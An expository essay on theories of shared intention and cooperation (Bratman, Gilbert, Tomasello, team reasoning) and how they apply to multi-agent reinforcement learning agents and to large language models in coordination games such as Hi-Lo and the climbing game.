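Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, begins with one person's plans. Someone who decides to visit a sister in Boston next month leaves most of the details open. The decision still creates rational pressure to find the means (a plane ticket), to avoid plans that clash with it, and not to reopen the question without new information. Bratman builds shared intention mainly from plans of this kind. For Vera and Paul, the conditions are these:

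1. Each intends that the two of them carry the table upstairs.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. In Bratman's own example of a joint trip, this excludes throwing the other traveller into the boot of the car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other as they go.
4. Other things equal, each person's intention will last if, and only if, the other's does.
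5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

These conditions imply that each person is ready to help the other. If Vera's grip slips, Paul has a reason to steady the table, because her part is a means to something he intends. Their motives may differ. Vera may want the table upstairs while Paul only wants the exercise.

Bratman uses the fourth condition to answer the objection that Paul can't intend what Vera does because he doesn't control her. If Paul can be confident that Vera will keep to the plan as long as he does, he can reasonably regard the outcome as depending on his own intention.

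For Bratman, whether Paul is irrational to walk off at the landing depends on what he now intends. If he still intends that they carry the table up, walking off is irrational, like intending to fly to Boston and never buying a ticket. If he has changed his mind, the shared intention is over. He may still owe Vera something because he promised to help, but that is an ordinary moral obligation, not part of the shared intention itself.

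### A commitment neither can cancel alone

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) treats the obligation as central. Vera has the standing to call Paul back and rebuke him, which a neighbour watching from the hall does not obviously have. Paul should also have got Vera's agreement before he stopped.

Gilbert explains both points by a joint commitment. Two people have a collective goal if they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", meaning that they are to act so as to emulate a single endorser. They become committed by openly expressing their readiness to each other, so that each knows the other is ready and knows that this is known. Saying "Shall we take this up?" and answering "Sure" is normally enough. Neither can then cancel the commitment alone, unless they had an understanding that either could.

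The resulting obligations are not moral ones. Two thieves carrying a stolen table owe it to each other to keep carrying it, although morally they should put it down. According to Gilbert, Vera and Paul each have the right to complain, and to demand that the other conform to the commitment, because they imposed it together.

So two people can have a collective goal that neither wants to reach. In Gilbert's example, Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank. Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway, and José plans to complain about his knee. Getting to the bank is still their collective goal. Likewise, Paul would have needed Vera's agreement to leave even if she had privately hoped to give up at the landing.

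### Joint goals, joint attention and roles

Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, ask how people evolved such capacities. They propose that early humans came to depend on foraging together in situations like the stag hunt. People who needed their partners had a direct interest in their partners' welfare, and could shun those who cheated.

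Tomasello argues that humans evolved in this setting the ability to form joint goals. Each partner wants them to act together, and both know they share this goal. They attend jointly to whatever matters for the goal, each from their own perspective, and understand both roles well enough to swap them. Later, as groups competed with one another, humans extended these skills from temporary partnerships to whole groups, with conventions, norms and institutions. Tomasello and colleagues call the earlier stage joint intentionality and the later one collective intentionality.

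Tomasello's account also accommodates Gilbert's idea of commitment. Partners who might be tempted to leave can first make a joint commitment, and each may then protest if the other defects. Vera could therefore tell Paul that he shouldn't leave, or hold out his end of the table to draw him back in. If their group has a norm about finishing such jobs, the neighbour in the hall may object too. Unlike the philosophers' definitions, this account makes predictions about development and other species, which psychologists have tested on children and apes.

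### What a common-reward agent lacks

Suppose two agents trained by MADDPG under a common reward are carrying the table instead of Vera and Paul. Delivering it earns the team 10, and the second flight of stairs will require effort worth 2 from each agent, so each can expect 10 − 4 = 6 from finishing. If a parcel turns up that one agent could deliver alone, for a net team gain of 7, a well-trained agent will drop the table. If the net gain is only 5, it will carry on. Such an agent is more dependable than Paul in one respect, because it never deserts its partner for private gain, but it stays only because of the reward of 6 it expects from finishing.

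On Searle's account, the trained agent has no intention that refers to what "we" are doing. In training, each actor searches only for a better action of its own, like the cook who stirs because someone else happens to be pouring. Ludwig also notes that Searle counted a state as mental only if it was conscious or disposed to produce a conscious state. On this view, if the agent has no capacity for consciousness, it has no intentions of any kind, and a better reward or training method wouldn't change that.

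A MADDPG actor doesn't meet all of Bratman's conditions, because it has no settled plan and doesn't represent its partner's intentions. It chooses each action afresh from the latest observation, so it has no earlier decision to follow. It does have a counterpart of the first condition, since its reward depends on what the pair achieves, and it will learn to help where helping raises the return. Bratman also claims only that the five conditions are sufficient, and allows that other psychological mechanisms might serve the same function, so his theory alone doesn't show that these agents fail to act together.

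Gilbert's negative answer is firmer. In *Walking Together* (Gilbert, 1990), Jack and Sue each have the goal of continuing to walk side by side, and both know this. They may even tell each other so. If Jack then draws ahead, Sue can think him foolish for acting against his own goal, but she has no right to rebuke him. Two agents with a common reward are at best in the same position, and being able to announce their goals to each other wouldn't be enough to bind them.

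In Tomasello's view, the agents have the interdependence from which human cooperation is supposed to have grown, but they neither know that they share a goal nor understand each other's roles. Each MADDPG actor learns only its own part and would fail if it had to switch roles with its partner.

Bratman's are the easiest of these missing features to implement in a planner. A program needs no notion of obligation to store a goal that describes what both agents will do, model the partner's plan, check that the two plans are compatible, and drop the goal if the partner drops it.

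Gilbert's joint commitments are the hardest to express as reward. Treating the commitment like a recorded promise, and subtracting a penalty k whenever an agent leaves without its partner's release, fails because the agent will still leave whenever it gains more than k by doing so. Gilbert holds that personal inclinations and desires are not enough to outweigh a joint commitment. If this is taken strictly and applied to gambles, an agent would have to refuse any personal gain that carried the slightest risk of a breach. Such preferences violate continuity, so by Bowling and colleagues' theorem no reward can express them.

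A very large penalty k would produce nearly the same behaviour wherever the possible gains are limited. But the partner would still have no authority of its own, because the designer would have imposed the requirement, not the two agents. Gilbert follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing between being obliged to do something, as prudence may oblige us, and having an obligation to do it. A penalty can oblige an agent to act, but it does not create an obligation.

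### Whether obligation belongs in the definition

Bratman and Gilbert both object that Searle's we-intentions, held in separate heads, leave out the practical relations between the participants (Bratman 2022, *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*). Searle could reply, based on his second constraint, that Vera's state of mind may be the same whether or not Paul exists, even though they can carry the table together only if he does. On this reply, we-intentions can still describe Vera's state of mind, but a shared intention also needs a relation between her and Paul.

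Ludwig also doubts that the state has to be primitive. It is unclear what it would mean for one person to be in the state "we intend", whereas "I intend that we carry the table" can be understood with the concepts we already use for individual action. This brings the theory much closer to Bratman's.

Bratman's account is usually criticized for requiring elaborate thoughts that few people have while carrying furniture together. Pacherie (2007), in *Is collective intentionality really primitive?*, finds that Bratman avoids some of Searle's problems but places too heavy a cognitive burden on the participants. Bratman replies that most of the content can stay implicit. Paul need not think about Vera's subplans if he is disposed to keep track of them and to react with something like "oh darn it!" when he notices that he has let her down. This reply makes the theory more plausible as an account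 of people, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. If dispositions are enough, a trained policy that reliably supports its partner and corrects its own lapses comes closer to having a shared intention.

Gilbert's main objection to Bratman is that interlocking intentions don't make cooperation stable enough. In her reply to him, *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, a customer, Dee, wants to buy human-like creatures that can carry a heavy table up the steps to her house. The Bratman firm's creatures have interlocking intentions, but any of them can change its mind. If one adopted the novelist Ayn Rand's defense of selfishness, nothing would stop it from quitting on the steps. Dee buys the Gilbert firm's creatures, who understand that they can't cancel a joint commitment alone and that they risk a rebuke if they break it.

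Bratman used the same novelist to argue the opposite. Four admirers of Ayn Rand who all insist that they owe one another nothing can still play a string quartet. They play together because each intends that they play, fits their own part to the others' and responds to them. Bratman adds that any general link between shared intention and obligation would have to account for activities that are trivial, immoral, or the product of coercion or deceit. Gilbert answers that the obligations in question aren't moral, and leaves worries about coercion to moral theory. Dee's choice is a good argument for giving partners a sense of commitment, but it doesn't show that partners without one aren't acting together. The quartet is a plausible example of people who act together without a sense of commitment.

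They also disagree about Marta and José. As Bratman points out, neither of them intends that they walk to the bank, and given their actual intentions, we should expect the walk to break down. A "collective goal" of this sort can justify criticism, but it doesn't explain behaviour the way an intention does.

Part of the disagreement comes from a misreading of "plural subject", Gilbert's term for people who are jointly committed, which can sound like a group mind. In the interview *Margaret Gilbert (UC Irvine)*, she complains that Bratman and Searle took the phrase to mean a state of mind over and above those of the individuals.

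Gilbert also holds that people who act together understand that they have these obligations, which can be tested. Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, gave 92 people versions of a story in which Olive tells a passer-by that "our intention is to hike to the top of the hill". When Olive and her companion Ned had planned the hike together and still meant to finish it, participants rated her statement 4.56 out of 5 for accuracy. When both had secretly decided to stop halfway, the rating fell to 2.43, no higher than the 2.86 it received when the two had only met on the path. Ratings of whether Ned and Olive had a commitment followed much the same pattern, and a second experiment with simpler wording gave similar results.

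On Gilbert's theory, the secret changes of mind should have made no difference. Ratings of obligation didn't differ between the versions, perhaps because "obligation" seemed too strong a word for a casual hike. Participants may also not have used "intention" and "commitment" in Gilbert's technical sense. The results weaken the claim that Gilbert has described how people ordinarily think, but they don't rule out joint commitments.

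Michael and Butterfill also describe a 2021 study by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, in which people seemed to think that someone who leaves a joint activity must notify the partner but needn't ask permission. The philosopher Guido Löhr objected that the study applied different standards, asking whether one "should" notify the partner but whether one "has to" ask permission. If the finding holds, ordinary opinion lies somewhere between Bratman and Gilbert. Computer scientists had used a similar rule to build teams in the 1990s.

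### Joint intentions in software

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes simulated helicopter pilots that coordinated by following plans written in advance. In one exercise, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Programmers could patch each failure after it happened, but they couldn't foresee new ones.

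Tambe turned to a theory that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had published in 1991. Their example was the difference between ordinary traffic and a convoy. Drivers in both coordinate, but only those in the convoy have a common goal to which they are committed. Cohen and Levesque defined the commitment as a joint persistent goal. Let p be the completion of the task and q the condition that makes it worth doing. A team has a joint persistent goal to achieve p if:

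1. the members mutually believe that p is not yet true;
2. they mutually know that they all want p to become true;
3. until they mutually know that p is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant (because q is false), they mutually believe that each holds p as a weak goal.

To hold p as a weak goal, a member must either believe that p is still false and continue to want it, or have privately discovered that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and be committed to making this mutually believed. In practice, this commitment usually means telling the others.

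Suppose Paul sees from the landing that the door upstairs is too narrow for the table. He no longer has to carry it, but he has to tell Vera. He doesn't need her permission, though he would on Gilbert's account. If he were only bored, he couldn't change his mind and leave, because boredom is not one of the three permitted grounds. Bratman's account would let him leave in that case.

The theory of SharedPlans, which Barbara Grosz developed with Candace Sidner and Sarit Kraus, produces much the same behaviour using an individual attitude instead of a joint one. This attitude, called "intending that", can be directed at a partner's action or at the action of the whole group, much like Bratman's first condition. In a full SharedPlan, the members mutually believe that each intends that the group do the task, and they agree on a recipe for it. For every step, some member or subgroup has a complete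 plan, and the others intend that this member or subgroup be able to carry it out. Most real teams have only a partial plan and fill it in as they go. Tambe notes that members then have to work out for themselves when to speak. Paul tells Vera that a step is finished because he intends that they do the next one and infers that she can't start until she knows.

Tambe's own system, STEAM, took its commitments from Cohen and Levesque and its treatment of layered and incomplete plans partly from SharedPlans. It consisted of 283 general rules, which Tambe used for teams of up to sixteen simulated helicopters and for simulated football players. Before a joint activity, the leader broadcasts a request, and nobody starts until all the members have confirmed. An agent can end the activity only by updating what the team mutually believes, so a commander can't go home without the team knowing. If a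 member drops out of an essential role, the others look for a substitute whose current role isn't essential, and the substitute announces the change. An agent like this in Vera's place would start looking for someone to take Paul's end after he left.

Messages cost time and can give away a position, so STEAM agents don't always send them. Tambe has an agent report the end of an activity only if

τ · C_mt > C_c

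where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, C_mt is the cost of the team falling out of step, and C_c is the cost of the message. With τ = 0.1 and a message cost of 2, an enemy tank that could cost the team 50 is worth reporting, because 0.1 × 50 = 5. A waypoint that everyone can probably see, with a possible cost of 5, is not.

These are all losses to the team, so the rule weighs messages as a common reward would. Agents trained under a common reward could in principle learn to communicate in the same situations, because a partner's wasted effort lowers their own return. They would have to learn this by trial and error, whereas a STEAM agent can derive from its commitment that it needs to communicate, even in situations its programmers never considered.

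STEAM had its own limits. Programmers supplied the costs, the agents estimated probabilities only as low, medium or high, and a leader resolved disagreements. Zhao's complaint that designers settle cooperation in advance also applies to STEAM, since its agents never decide whether to be a team.

### When a group counts as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) judge whether a group is a collective agent by how it behaves, not by what its members think. They start from a detailed causal model, in which every member is a separate agent, and look for a simpler model in which one rational agent stands in for the group. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model predicts correctly, including when someone intervenes to change the members' preferences or circumstances. To rule out empty cases, such as an "agent" that is indifferent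 to everything, they define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour changes with its circumstances.

Jørgensen and colleagues use the actor-critic method as one example. The actor is trained to get a high estimate from the critic, and the critic is trained to be accurate, so neither is trained to maximise the reward itself. Yet they prove that, for a single decision, modelling the pair as one reward-maximising agent gives the right predictions under intervention.

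They also simulated 1,000 citizens across five countries, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They tested whether treating each country as one agent would predict the effect of changing citizens' preferences. Compared with a baseline that assumed no effect, this approach reduced the prediction error by 88.6% when the median vote decided, and by 95.0% under a more elaborate voting scheme called VCG. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 9.3% larger than the baseline's. Collective agency in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on how a group combines its members' wishes.

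A common reward doesn't guarantee a shared intention. Two stag hunters who have settled on hunting hare will keep doing so even under a common reward. A single agent controlling both would switch them to stag, so it would be a poor model of this pair. In Zhao's Imagined We model, each member infers what such a controller would aim for.

The test can also give different results from the philosophers' accounts. The people running from the rain might well pass it, since an agent that wanted everyone dry would send them all to the shelter, and would send them elsewhere if someone moved the shelter. But Searle chose them as a clear case of people who are not acting together. Vera and Paul stop behaving like one agent as soon as he walks off, but Gilbert holds that their joint commitment remains in force until Vera agrees to end it.

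## The view that cooperators reason as a team

Theories of team reasoning start with how each partner works out what to do, whereas theories of shared intention mostly start with partners who already know what they mean to do together. The standard example in team reasoning is a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players choose between High and Low without talking to each other. Each player gets 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

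Nearly everyone chooses High. *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2006) reports an experiment with neutral labels in which 54 of 56 students chose High, whether it paid ten times as much as Low or only a ninth more. The puzzle is why choosing High is rational.

### Why best replies don't single out High

Suppose a player thinks the partner will choose High with probability p. High is worth 10p on average and Low is worth 1 − p, so High is better when p is above 1/11. This threshold is low, but a perfectly rational player still needs a reason to think p exceeds it. The partner will choose High only if the partner expects the player to, which depends on what the partner thinks the player expects, and so on. Knowing that both players are rational doesn't end this regress, because two players who expect Low from each other are also rational to choose Low. Gold and Sugden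 conclude that no valid chain of reasoning leads from the players' rationality to High.

Caring about the partner doesn't resolve Hi-Lo, because the two players already get the same payoff in every outcome. If a player puts weight w on the partner's payoff, both choosing High is still worth 10(1 − w) + 10w = 10, and the other outcomes don't change either. A common reward doubles every payoff, so the confidence a player needs that the partner will choose High stays at 1/11, whereas in the stag hunt a common reward halved the confidence a hunter needed. Karpus and Gold (2016) also point out in *Team Reasoning* that replacing each player's payoffs with the team's ranking of the outcomes doesn't change the structure of Hi-Lo.

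### Changing who is reasoning

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold propose to leave the payoffs alone and change the question, from "What should I do?" to "What should we do?" In Gold and Sugden's version, a member of a group S reasons from four premises:

1. I belong to S.
2. All the members identify with S, which means that they think of the group as a single agent.
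3. They all want U, a measure of the group's success, to be as high as possible.
4. One combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other.

The last three premises must be common knowledge in the group, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The conclusion is that I should do my part in A. In Hi-Lo, A is the outcome where both players choose High, and the player reaches this conclusion without estimating p.

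Gold and Sugden also use team reasoning to explain what makes an intention collective. Suppose two people repeatedly want the same resource, and by custom one always takes it while the other backs down. Their intentions fit together, and Gold and Sugden argue that the core of Bratman's account would count this as a shared activity unless he adds conditions that themselves need explaining. Gold and Sugden's own account doesn't count it, because each person reasoned as an individual. By the same test, two people who both choose High have a collective intention only if they reached it by team reasoning, which their choices alone don't show.

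Supporters of the theory disagree about when people start to think as "we". Bacharach thought it depended on how they see the situation, much as a drawing can look like a goblet or two faces but never both at once. A game is more likely to prompt people to think as "we" if it has an equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than they could be, and less likely to if a player can gain by double-crossing a partner. In Sugden's view, people choose to endorse team reasoning, and they should act on it only when they have reason to believe that others endorse it too. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that binds a country only once enough others have ratified it. The philosopher Susan Hurley held that choosing to think as "we" can be rational, because people may see that they would reach their own goals better as part of a group. Karpus and Gold doubt this, because anyone who asks "Should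 I think as I or as we?" is already thinking as an individual.

The difference between Bacharach and Sugden matters in the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a single cooperator raises the pair's total from 2 to 5. If the team wants the highest total, a player who reasons as Bacharach describes should cooperate even if the partner probably isn't thinking as "we", and may well end up with 0. Sugden's player would first want some assurance that the partner is thinking as "we". A player who gave both payoffs equal weight would also always cooperate, so cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence for team reasoning. Hi-Lo is a better test because concern for the partner makes no difference there.

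Supporters also disagree about what a team should aim for. Many examples use the average payoff. But Karpus and Gold describe a dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2, while one player's defection gives that player 5 and the partner 0. The average is then highest, at 2.5, when one player gets nothing. Sugden instead requires that every member get more from the joint action than they could be sure of getting alone, a requirement that a common reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning doesn't impose.

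### How people choose

The main rival explanation is that people reason in levels. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and higher-level players reply to the levels below them. In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player expects a payoff of 5 from High and 0.5 from Low, so they choose High without reasoning as a team.

Another explanation is that players choose an option that stands out, called a focal point. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. Some players may choose what stands out to them, or what they expect to stand out to their partner, but team reasoning can explain many focal points too. *Explaining strategic coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) also lists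 social projection, the idea that players expect others to choose as they do.

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tried to separate team reasoning from levels of reasoning. In one of their games, players had to match on one of four options, three worth 10 to each player and one worth 9. A level-1 player assumes that the partner picks at random, which makes each 10 worth 2.5 on average and the 9 worth 2.25, so this player would never choose the 9. A team reasoner would choose it, because nothing distinguishes the three 10s. Two players who both try for a 10 will match only a third of the time, for an average of 3.33 each, while two who both choose the 9 are certain to get it.

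The experiment in Amsterdam supported team reasoning, and the one in Nottingham supported levels of reasoning. Karpus and Gold report that the verbal questions participants also answered may explain the difference. In Amsterdam these questions involved finding the odd one out, while in Nottingham they left more room for personal favourites, and participants may have carried these habits over to the numbers. Karpus and Gold also review a later experiment by Faillo and colleagues, in which team reasoning predicted the most common choice in 7 of 11 games. Its predictions failed mainly where the option easiest to coordinate on paid less than the others.

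Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, found a game for which the two theories make clearly different predictions. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount, and if they don't, each loses the larger of the two. Against a random partner, choosing 10 loses 8 on average and choosing 2 or 3 loses 5.2, so the levels-of-reasoning theory predicts 2 or 3, while team reasoning predicts 10. Of 44 people, 64% chose 10 and 7% chose 2 or 3. When a computer drew the partner's number at random, only 6 of the 44 chose 10. In harder versions, where players had to do some mathematics to find the best match, about half still chose the team's best option.

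This is strong evidence that most people don't coordinate by replying to an imagined random partner. It is weaker evidence for team reasoning, because a third of the players in the first version chose something else, and because Bardsley and Ule recorded choices, which several kinds of reasoning could produce. For example, a player who expected the partner to choose 10 would choose it too.

### Learning High by trial and error

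Suppose two independent learners play Hi-Lo. Both start with random policies, so each finds that High brings 5 on average and Low brings 0.5. Both shift towards High, which makes High better still, and they settle on it without representing any "we". A learner would turn to Low only if its partner chose High less than one time in eleven, which might happen if the partner came from a group that had settled on Low.

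Gold and Sugden accept that players who expect a random partner will choose High, but they find it unsatisfactory to need imperfect rationality to explain such a simple choice. Their objection is fair against a theory of ideal reasoners, but trained agents aren't ideal reasoners. They learn from experience, so they never face the regress about what each expects of the other. Hi-Lo therefore doesn't show that learners need team reasoning to coordinate.

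A new learner effectively does the same calculation as a level-1 player. The calculation works in Hi-Lo because High is both part of the best joint outcome and the best reply to a random partner. In other games, these are different actions.

### The climbing game

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced the climbing game in 1998. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) gives its payoffs, which both agents receive in full:

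| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents do best when both choose A. But with a partner that chooses at random, the first agent averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, and the second averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both learn to choose C, which never gives either of them a loss, and they get 5.

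*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how the agents then reach a better outcome. While the second agent mostly chooses C, the first can get 6 by switching to B. The second agent then does better by switching to B as well, which gives both 7. The first switch can happen only when the agents have nearly stopped exploring, because if the second agent still picks at random more than 12% of the time, the risk of −30 outweighs the first agent's gain.

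The agents stop improving once both play B. An agent that tries A alone gets −30, and A becomes the better choice only if the partner plays A more than about 47% of the time (assuming it otherwise plays B). Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. An action that is part of the best joint action looks bad because it does badly with most of the actions a partner might take.

The agents always receive the same reward, so making them care more about each other would change nothing. Team reasoners who knew the table would both choose A. The comparison is a little unfair because the learners have to discover the payoffs by trying actions. But a learner that kept a separate estimate for each of the nine joint actions would soon find the one with a payoff of 11, so ignorance of the payoffs is only part of the problem. Team reasoners, as the theories describe them, compare joint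 actions and then do their own part in the best one, and the independent learners have no way of doing this.

Claus and Boutilier's other example, the penalty game, is hard for team reasoners too. Two joint actions each yield 10 and a safe one yields 2, but if the players choose parts of different best actions, they incur a penalty that researchers set as high as 100. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that agents can do arbitrarily badly in such games if each independently picks its part of some best joint action. Gold and Sugden's reasoning doesn't apply here, because their fourth premise requires a single best combination. With a penalty of 100, two players who each picked one of the two best actions at random would average −45. Players who allowed for this would choose the safe 2, like those who chose the 9 over the three 10s.

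### Methods for finding the better equilibrium

More information during training isn't enough to solve the climbing game. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares methods with centralised and decentralised critics over 50 runs each, and both kinds miss the best outcome. A centralised critic can learn that the reward is 11 when both agents play A, but each actor still adjusts only its own action, and its partner rarely plays A.

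Optimistic methods such as distributed Q-learning do better, since a single reward of 11 is enough to keep a learner choosing A. But suppose that both agents choosing B yielded 14 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average reward would still be 7, yet an optimistic learner would value B at 14 and prefer it to A. *SCC-rFMQ Learning in Cooperative Markov Games with Continuous Actions* (2018) uses a partly random climbing game to illustrate this problem.

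If five agents each choose independently and at random among ten actions, they produce a given joint action on average once in 100,000 tries. *MESA* (2024) instead has agents learn exploration policies on a set of training tasks, then use them to explore a new task together. The paper's analysis of the climbing game shows that even a simple structured strategy can make exploration much more efficient.

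The method closest to team reasoning is Pareto Actor-Critic, from *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Each agent learns the values of joint actions and updates its own policy as if its partner will do whatever is best for both. In the climbing game this makes A worth 11, B worth 7 and C worth at most 6, so both agents learn to choose A. The method reached the best outcome in matrix games of this kind. Its tests also included grid tasks, such as pushing a boulder, in which an agent receives a penalty for trying alone.

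So a learning algorithm can choose a better equilibrium without any change to the reward. But the designer has to build in the assumption that the partner is on the same team, which is close to Gold and Sugden's second premise. An agent that keeps this assumption with a partner who plays B loses 30. The agents have nothing like the assurance that Sugden requires.

These methods also lack general guarantees. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the standard fixes for relative overgeneralisation target the faulty averages, and no convergence theorem justifies them.

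### Tacit coordination in language models

Language models, like people, can read the options and payoffs before they choose. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 of them on 14 questions from each of the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments. In one, players choose between Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, each worth 10. The instructions told players either to just pick an option, to guess a partner's choice, or to coordinate with a partner. About 50 people had answered in each city, and each model answered every question 90 times.

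The measure of agreement is the chance that two randomly drawn players choose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The average scores for people and for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, were:

| | Amsterdam: pick | Amsterdam: coordinate | Nottingham: pick | Nottingham: coordinate |
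|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

These figures compare models with others of the same family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the models coordinated about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly less well than people in Nottingham.

The change in score from "pick" to "coordinate" is more informative than the totals. People's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while neither model family's rose by more than 0.29. People evidently choose differently when they need to match a partner. The models agree mostly because they tend to give the same answers even under "pick", so their high scores are weak evidence of team reasoning.

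Single questions show the same contrast. When asked to coordinate on a prize, people scored 4.33, mostly by choosing "win money". The models scored 2.71, slightly below their 2.8 when just picking. From a list of years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number, while people guessing a partner's choice favoured 2000.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option on the list. Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options, so choosing the first one works only if the partner happens to see them in the same order. Telling the models that they and their partner came from Nottingham raised the score for coordinating on a time of the week to 4.74, because nearly every answer was then Saturday night. The seven models in the main analysis date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the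 strongest current ones, so newer models may not share all these tendencies.

The study also included a bargaining game in which two players decide which of them gets each disc on a board. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Two people earned 51.5 points between them, and a person paired with the language model earned about 61. A person earned more, between 66 and 76, when paired with a program that followed a fixed rule that was easy to anticipate, giving each disc to the nearer player.

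Models can give the same answers as one another but different answers from people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from people and GPT-oss-120B on the coordination questions, agreement was 0.54 lower than among people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. Telling the model where its partner came from reduced these gaps to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

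## The view that simple mechanisms and learned norms are enough

Gold and Sugden's team reasoners have to compare whole combinations of actions, and Bratman's partners have to respond to each other's intentions. Some psychologists doubt that two people carrying a table need to do either. They explain much of coordination through simpler abilities, such as noticing that a job needs two people and predicting when the other person will lift. Other researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, think that people usually do what is normal for someone in their position, without calculating what will bring the most reward.

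### A goal, a task and something else

*A minimal architecture for joint action* (Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues, 2010) describes a woman helping to lift a two-handled picnic basket into a car. She has to represent the goal (the basket in the boot) and her own task (raising one handle), and to realise that her task alone won't achieve the goal. Vesper and colleagues write this as ME + X, where X is whatever does the rest. In the simplest cases she needn't represent her partner's task, or even think of the partner as someone with intentions.

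People use these representations to monitor whether the actions are going as planned and to predict what will happen in the next moments. They seem to predict others' actions partly by simulating the movements they would make themselves. For example, pianists playing one part of a duet kept better time with a recording of themselves than with a recording of another pianist. People also make their behaviour easier to follow, using what Vesper and colleagues call coordination smoothers. When duet partners could hear less of the music, they raised their fingers higher and moved their heads more in time with each other.

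A trained agent could do most of this. It performs its own task, it can observe its partner, and its network can learn to predict what comes next. But it may not represent a goal, because a policy can turn observations into actions without representing the outcome of those actions.

Philosophers can reply that ME + X is too permissive. Vesper and colleagues allow X to be another agent "or some other force", so a woman who lifts one handle while a winch lifts the other would satisfy the formula. Chimpanzees that pull a rope together may likewise treat each other as tools. Searle and Bratman want to know what separates such cases from acting together, but Vesper and colleagues leave this open because they don't define joint action. They concede that theories of language and intention better explain long-term planning, but object that those theories can't explain timing, because a pianist can't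 tell from interlocking intentions when the partner will strike the next note. The two kinds of theory are therefore mostly compatible, since Bratman's can explain why Vera and Paul turn up to move the table and the minimal architecture can explain how they keep it level.

### Being counted on

Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment*, take the same approach to what Gilbert considers essential to cooperation. They look for the simplest situation in which people feel committed, and find that it has two features:

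1. One person wants some outcome or is working towards it.
2. A second person's contribution is crucial to that outcome.

Carla is running for a lift, and Victor is standing inside next to the button. Carla senses that Victor is committed to holding the door to the extent that she expects him to hold it because she is trying to catch the lift and he is by the button. Victor feels committed to the extent that he is motivated by his belief that she expects this. Neither has promised anything, and either may have the feeling without the other person having it.

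This feeling comes in degrees, whereas commitment in Gilbert's sense either exists or doesn't. Michael and colleagues adapt Gilbert's own example of Polly and Pam, two factory workers who have fallen into the habit of smoking together during their break. If Polly doesn't turn up one day, she will probably feel that she owes Pam more of an explanation after three years than after three weeks. The feeling will also be stronger if Pam relies on Polly's lighter or climbs five flights of stairs to meet her.

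Michael and colleagues suggest two causes. One is "goal slippage", in which a person who notices someone else's goal starts to treat it as their own. They know of no direct evidence for this. The other is a preference for doing what others expect, which has some support from the dictator game. In this game, one player decides how to divide $10 with another. Many players chose to take $9 and leave the game instead, but only when the other person knew about the game. They seem to have paid a dollar to avoid facing that person's expectations.

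Such a feeling could make cooperation the better choice in more cases. In the stag hunt, suppose a hunter who goes after hare while the partner hunts stag feels bad about it, which lowers the hunter's payoff by d. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hare is now worth 3 − dp on average and stag is still worth 4p. Stag is better once p exceeds 3/(4 + d), so with d = 2 the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, with d = 3, defecting against a cooperator brings 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Defecting is still the best reply to a defector, because the feeling doesn't arise when the partner isn't relying on cooperation. A strong enough concern for the partner's payoff made cooperation best in every case, whereas this feeling supports cooperation only when the partner is relying on it.

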